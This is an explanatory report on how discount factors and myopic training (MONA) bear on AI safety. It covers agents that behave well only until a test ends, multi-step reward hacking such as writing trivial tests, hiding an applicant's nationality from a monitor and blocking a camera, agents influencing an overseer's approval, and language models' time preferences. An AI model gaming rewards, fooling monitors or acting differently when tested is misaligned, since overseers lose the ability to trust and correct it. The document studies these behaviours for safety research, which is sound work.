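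Discounting can affect whether a safety test exposes an agent that would misbehave. An agent might face a test that lasts 1,000 steps. If it misbehaves at the start, it gains one point, but its developers catch it and shut it down. If it behaves well throughout, it can take 1,000 points after the test. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those later points are worth only 0.04 at the start, so the agent misbehaves immediately and is caught. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 368, so the agent behaves well until the test is over.

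Cohen and colleagues propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and requiring developers to report on such systems. Regulators would have to judge how far ahead a system plans, which can be difficult if it behaves differently from how its developers trained it. *Position* (2025) instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously, which regulators may find easier to observe.

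### Planning one step at a time

Ordinary discounts are often too weak to prevent harmful plans, because many such plans take only a few steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which the developer discounts much more heavily, setting γ to 0. The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

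In one test environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for valid tests and for code that passes, say one point each. If the model writes thorough tests, its code might pass 60% of the time, for an average of 1.6 points. If it writes trivial tests that all have the same correct answer, it can earn 2 points with code that always gives that answer. Both kinds of tests earn the same reward on the first step, so trivial tests score higher at any γ above 0, and a γ of 0.99 would not prevent this.

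With MONA, each action is scored only on its own step:

score of an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The agent now gains nothing by writing trivial tests, because they only make it easier to earn the reward for the code, which comes in the next step. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, provides the approval by judging how useful the action is likely to be later and adding that judgment to the reward. The agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer expects the plan to be useful.

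The overseer must judge the plan before seeing how it turns out. If it approved tests only after the code had passed them, trivial tests would earn the most approval and the agent would again have a reason to write them. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though the agent still optimized only one step.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the MONA agent does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current step, for example by making a bad action look useful.

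### Results in three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in the following environments.

| Environment | What the designer wants | The multi-step reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Thorough tests and working code | Write trivial tests that any code can pass |
| Reviewing loan applications | A decision that ignores the applicant's nationality | Hide the nationality in notes that a monitor checks, then use it |
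| Moving blocks in front of a camera | Score with one block | Block the camera, then score twice |

The first two experiments used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. The third used a small grid world with longer runs. Ordinary training led to the reward hack in all three, and MONA prevented it.

In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues trained each method ten times. Ordinary training earned more training reward than MONA, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, where MONA's code did much better. Choosing between the two by training reward alone would therefore have selected the worse system.

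They also found that better foresight from the overseer improved the agent's behavior, and even noisy foresight could work well. These results are good evidence that the method works when the reward hack depends on an earlier step, but weaker evidence that it works on long tasks, since the only environment with more than two steps was a simple grid.

MONA can't prevent a reward hack that takes a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. A developer could also make it ineffective by making each step very long, because a system might then carry out a whole harmful plan within one step.

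### Harms that arrive late

An agent with a short horizon gives little weight to the distant future, which makes late power unattractive to it but also makes it careless about late harms. As the earlier calculations showed, it would accept destruction in the distant future, or a substantial chance of losing its whole future, for a small gain now.

The effect of a short horizon on safety depends on the kind of harm. An agent that must spend years gathering influence before it can do damage is safer with a short horizon. An agent that can do damage as a side effect of its daily work, such as by neglecting maintenance or slowly polluting a river, is more dangerous with one. MONA can reduce this problem if the overseer notices the delayed harm and withholds approval, but a plain discount has no equivalent correction.

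### The pressure to lengthen the horizon

Designers also have practical reasons to give up the protection of a short horizon. Thornley argues that an agent must be at least somewhat patient to be useful, and that more patience generally lets it be more useful. The agent that finds 50 facts now instead of 101 on the next step is easier to shut down, but few people would want to use it. Similarly, OpenAI lengthened its Dota 2 system's horizon during training because winning the game required long-term planning.

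MONA has a drawback of this kind too. It prevents excellent plans that people can't understand as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had no reason to learn it.

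For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. They want developers to understand it before training systems far more capable than people. But a developer whose competitors use longer horizons may be reluctant to accept lower performance, and performance will drop most on the long tasks where the protection matters most.

### Whether a system learns the discount it was trained with

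The protective argument assumes that a system trained with a short horizon will continue valuing only the near future. But training selects behavior, and the same behavior can fit many discount factors. Suppose an agent in training chooses between 10 points now and 20 points after 10 steps. It should wait both at γ = 0.99, where the later reward is worth 18.1 points, and with no discount. If all its training tasks are like this, its behavior doesn't show which goal it has learned. The difference appears only at longer delays. If the 20 points come after 100 steps, an agent that learned γ = 0.99 takes the 10 points, while one that learned an undiscounted goal waits.

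Blackwell's theorem makes this a general problem, because even perfect performance in training can't distinguish between discount factors above the critical value. Krakovna and Kramar describe a known case of an agent learning the wrong goal this way. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

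Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system may have a goal even if its training gives it no incentive to. If developers give a model a particular character, for example, it may pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They also note that language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, so training with a short horizon can produce behavior that works over a longer one.

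### Short-sighted learners that change their own future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies systems that affect the data they will receive later. It calls an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would discover that behavior with enough ability and training. A myopic algorithm, which considers only the current episode, can hide an incentive from the learner without removing it from the environment. The paper uses very simple environments as "unit tests" to check whether the incentive stays hidden. In these tests, some myopic learners still influenced later episodes.

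Choosing between versions of a system can favor those that increase later rewards, even when each version learns only from immediate reward (γ = 0). Suppose a news app earns 1 point a day by showing balanced articles. Sensational articles earn 0.9 points on the day but add 0.5 points the next day, because readers come back more often. A program that considers only today's reward chooses the balanced articles. But if the designer runs several versions for 30 days and keeps the one with the highest total, a version that shows sensational articles beats one that shows balanced articles by 41.5 points to 30.

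A short horizon in the learning algorithm is therefore not enough. The designer also has to check what determines which trained systems are kept, including comparisons between versions and the settings chosen for the next round of training.

### How language models value delayed money

Researchers have measured the time preferences that language models express by asking them to choose between sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. It then compared each model's choices with an exponential curve, as with a constant γ, and a hyperbolic curve with weights of 1/(1+kt), the form that Gabaix and Laibson derived for patient agents with noisy forecasts.

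The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, and the exponential curve fitted them worse. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve matters for later sums. If both curves halve the value of money after a year, they give those sums the following weights.

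| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 3% | 17% |
| 50 years | effectively zero | 2% |

But a hyperbolic curve can also be steep if k is large. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to the choices of an earlier group of models, with sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models discounted later money more steeply than people do. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show whether newer models discount less steeply than older ones.

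The discount in a training algorithm probably didn't produce either curve. A constant γ per token or per turn gives an exponential curve, and tokens and turns have no fixed relation to months. Psychologists often find hyperbolic discounting in people, so the models may have learned it from human writing. If so, changing γ in later training might have little effect on these answers.

The answers are also limited evidence about what a model would do. A model may prefer earlier money for reasons other than pure time preference, as people may when they make investment choices. A choice between two sums of money also doesn't show whether the model would give up reward early in a task to gain control later. Testing that would require tasks in which such a plan yields more reward only after delays much longer than those in training.
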